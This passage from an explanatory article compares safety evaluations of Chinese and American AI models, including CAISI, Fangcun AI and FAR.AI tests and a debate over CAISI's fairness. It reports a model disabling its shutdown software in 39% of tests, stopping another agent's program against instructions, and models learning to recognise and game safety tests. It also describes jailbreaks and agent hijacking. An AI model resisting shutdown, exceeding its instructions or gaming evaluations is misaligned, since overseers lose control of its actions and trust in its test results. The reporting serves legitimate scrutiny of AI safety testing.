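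The competition was less independent of the American labs than a purely academic test would be, because labs helped sponsor it and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. But the organizers hid the models' names from participants, so nobody could deliberately try less hard against Claude.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organization, ran 34 evaluations on the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of Luna's main rivals. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several areas, including scenarios that gave it an incentive to commit blackmail.

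In 39% of tests with a warning of imminent shutdown, it still disabled the software meant to shut it down. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. These are real weaknesses in a very widely used model, but AsiaOne doesn't report the same tests for Luna or Haiku 5.5, and American models have also ignored restrictions to finish a task.

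### What Chinese developers publish about safety

American labs' reports on cheap models vary a lot, but the better ones include refusal rates, jailbreak tests and assessments of severe risks. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on safeguards, agent security or hacking ability. A company that wanted those results before adopting the model had to wait about three weeks for the US government to run the tests.

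This makes it hard to know whether GLM-5.2's better resistance to hijacking came from deliberate safety training or from a general improvement in following instructions. It's also hard to know whether the next version will keep it.

Chinese developers report how capable their models are, sometimes more favorably than outside testers do. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI used tests it had committed to in advance, some of them not public, and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. This gap suggests that developers' safety scores would need outside checking too.

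Some Chinese organizations have tried to fix R1's weaknesses themselves, which they can do because its weights are public. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

### Is CAISI a fair judge?

Hartford, who makes open models without refusals, called the 2025 evaluation a "political hit piece". CAISI does have a political mandate. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and when the results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI also tested whether models repeat Chinese government narratives, and Hartford objected that it didn't check American models for American bias. Some of CAISI's benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't reproduce those tests.

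Some of Hartford's other criticisms are wrong. He wrote that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models, but one of the four American models it tested, gpt-oss, is open. He also thought CAISI had found DeepSeek more expensive per token, when it had measured cost per task. He has a point that one American open model is a small sample, and that including Llama or Mistral would have helped show whether the weaknesses were typical of open models or specific to DeepSeek.

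CAISI's later reports are the best evidence against the charge of bias. An agency that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would probably not have reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American competitor, or that known attacks couldn't hijack GLM-5.2. DeepSeek was also easier to hijack than Claude and GPT models in the hacking competition, although CAISI staff contributed to that paper too.

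A bigger problem with the 2025 results is that they describe models more than a year old, and both sides have released several generations since. CAISI acknowledges the general problem in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, arguing that security tests have to keep changing because attackers do. Citing "94% against 8%" as the current difference between Chinese and American models leaves out GLM-5.2.

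Newer tests have a different weakness, which is that models can recognize them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Fangcun also noticed V4.1 Flash recognizing tests. As with Haiku 4.5, better scores may therefore partly reflect a better ability to recognize tests.

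### Does it matter who hosts the model?

Hartford's strongest objection is that CAISI mixed up different ways of using DeepSeek: through DeepSeek's own service, on a private machine, or through another host. A test of the weights alone does not measure any protections that a host adds.

CAISI now states this limit. In its GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' classifiers, as they do for the public. The Chinese models ran on CAISI's servers with no added safeguards, and CAISI warns that testing them through a company's service might give different results.

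DeepSeek's official service, at least, doesn't seem to add much protection. The research organization FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro through that service, and *Security Stress Test* reports that three fairly simple methods succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. A third-party host might do better, but it would have to build its own protections.

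CAISI's comparison of a protected model with an unprotected one is realistic for a business choosing between Luna on OpenAI's servers and GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It is misleading for a business that would rent GLM-5.2 from a host that adds safeguards.

It's also the wrong comparison for a business that must run its model privately. That business can't use Luna, so it needs a test of how the bare weights of gpt-oss or Amazon's Ergo compare with those of GLM-5.2, with no extra protection on any of them. CAISI's published safeguard results don't include a separate score for any American open-weight model. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published eleven days before Ergo's release, concluded that the US had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.
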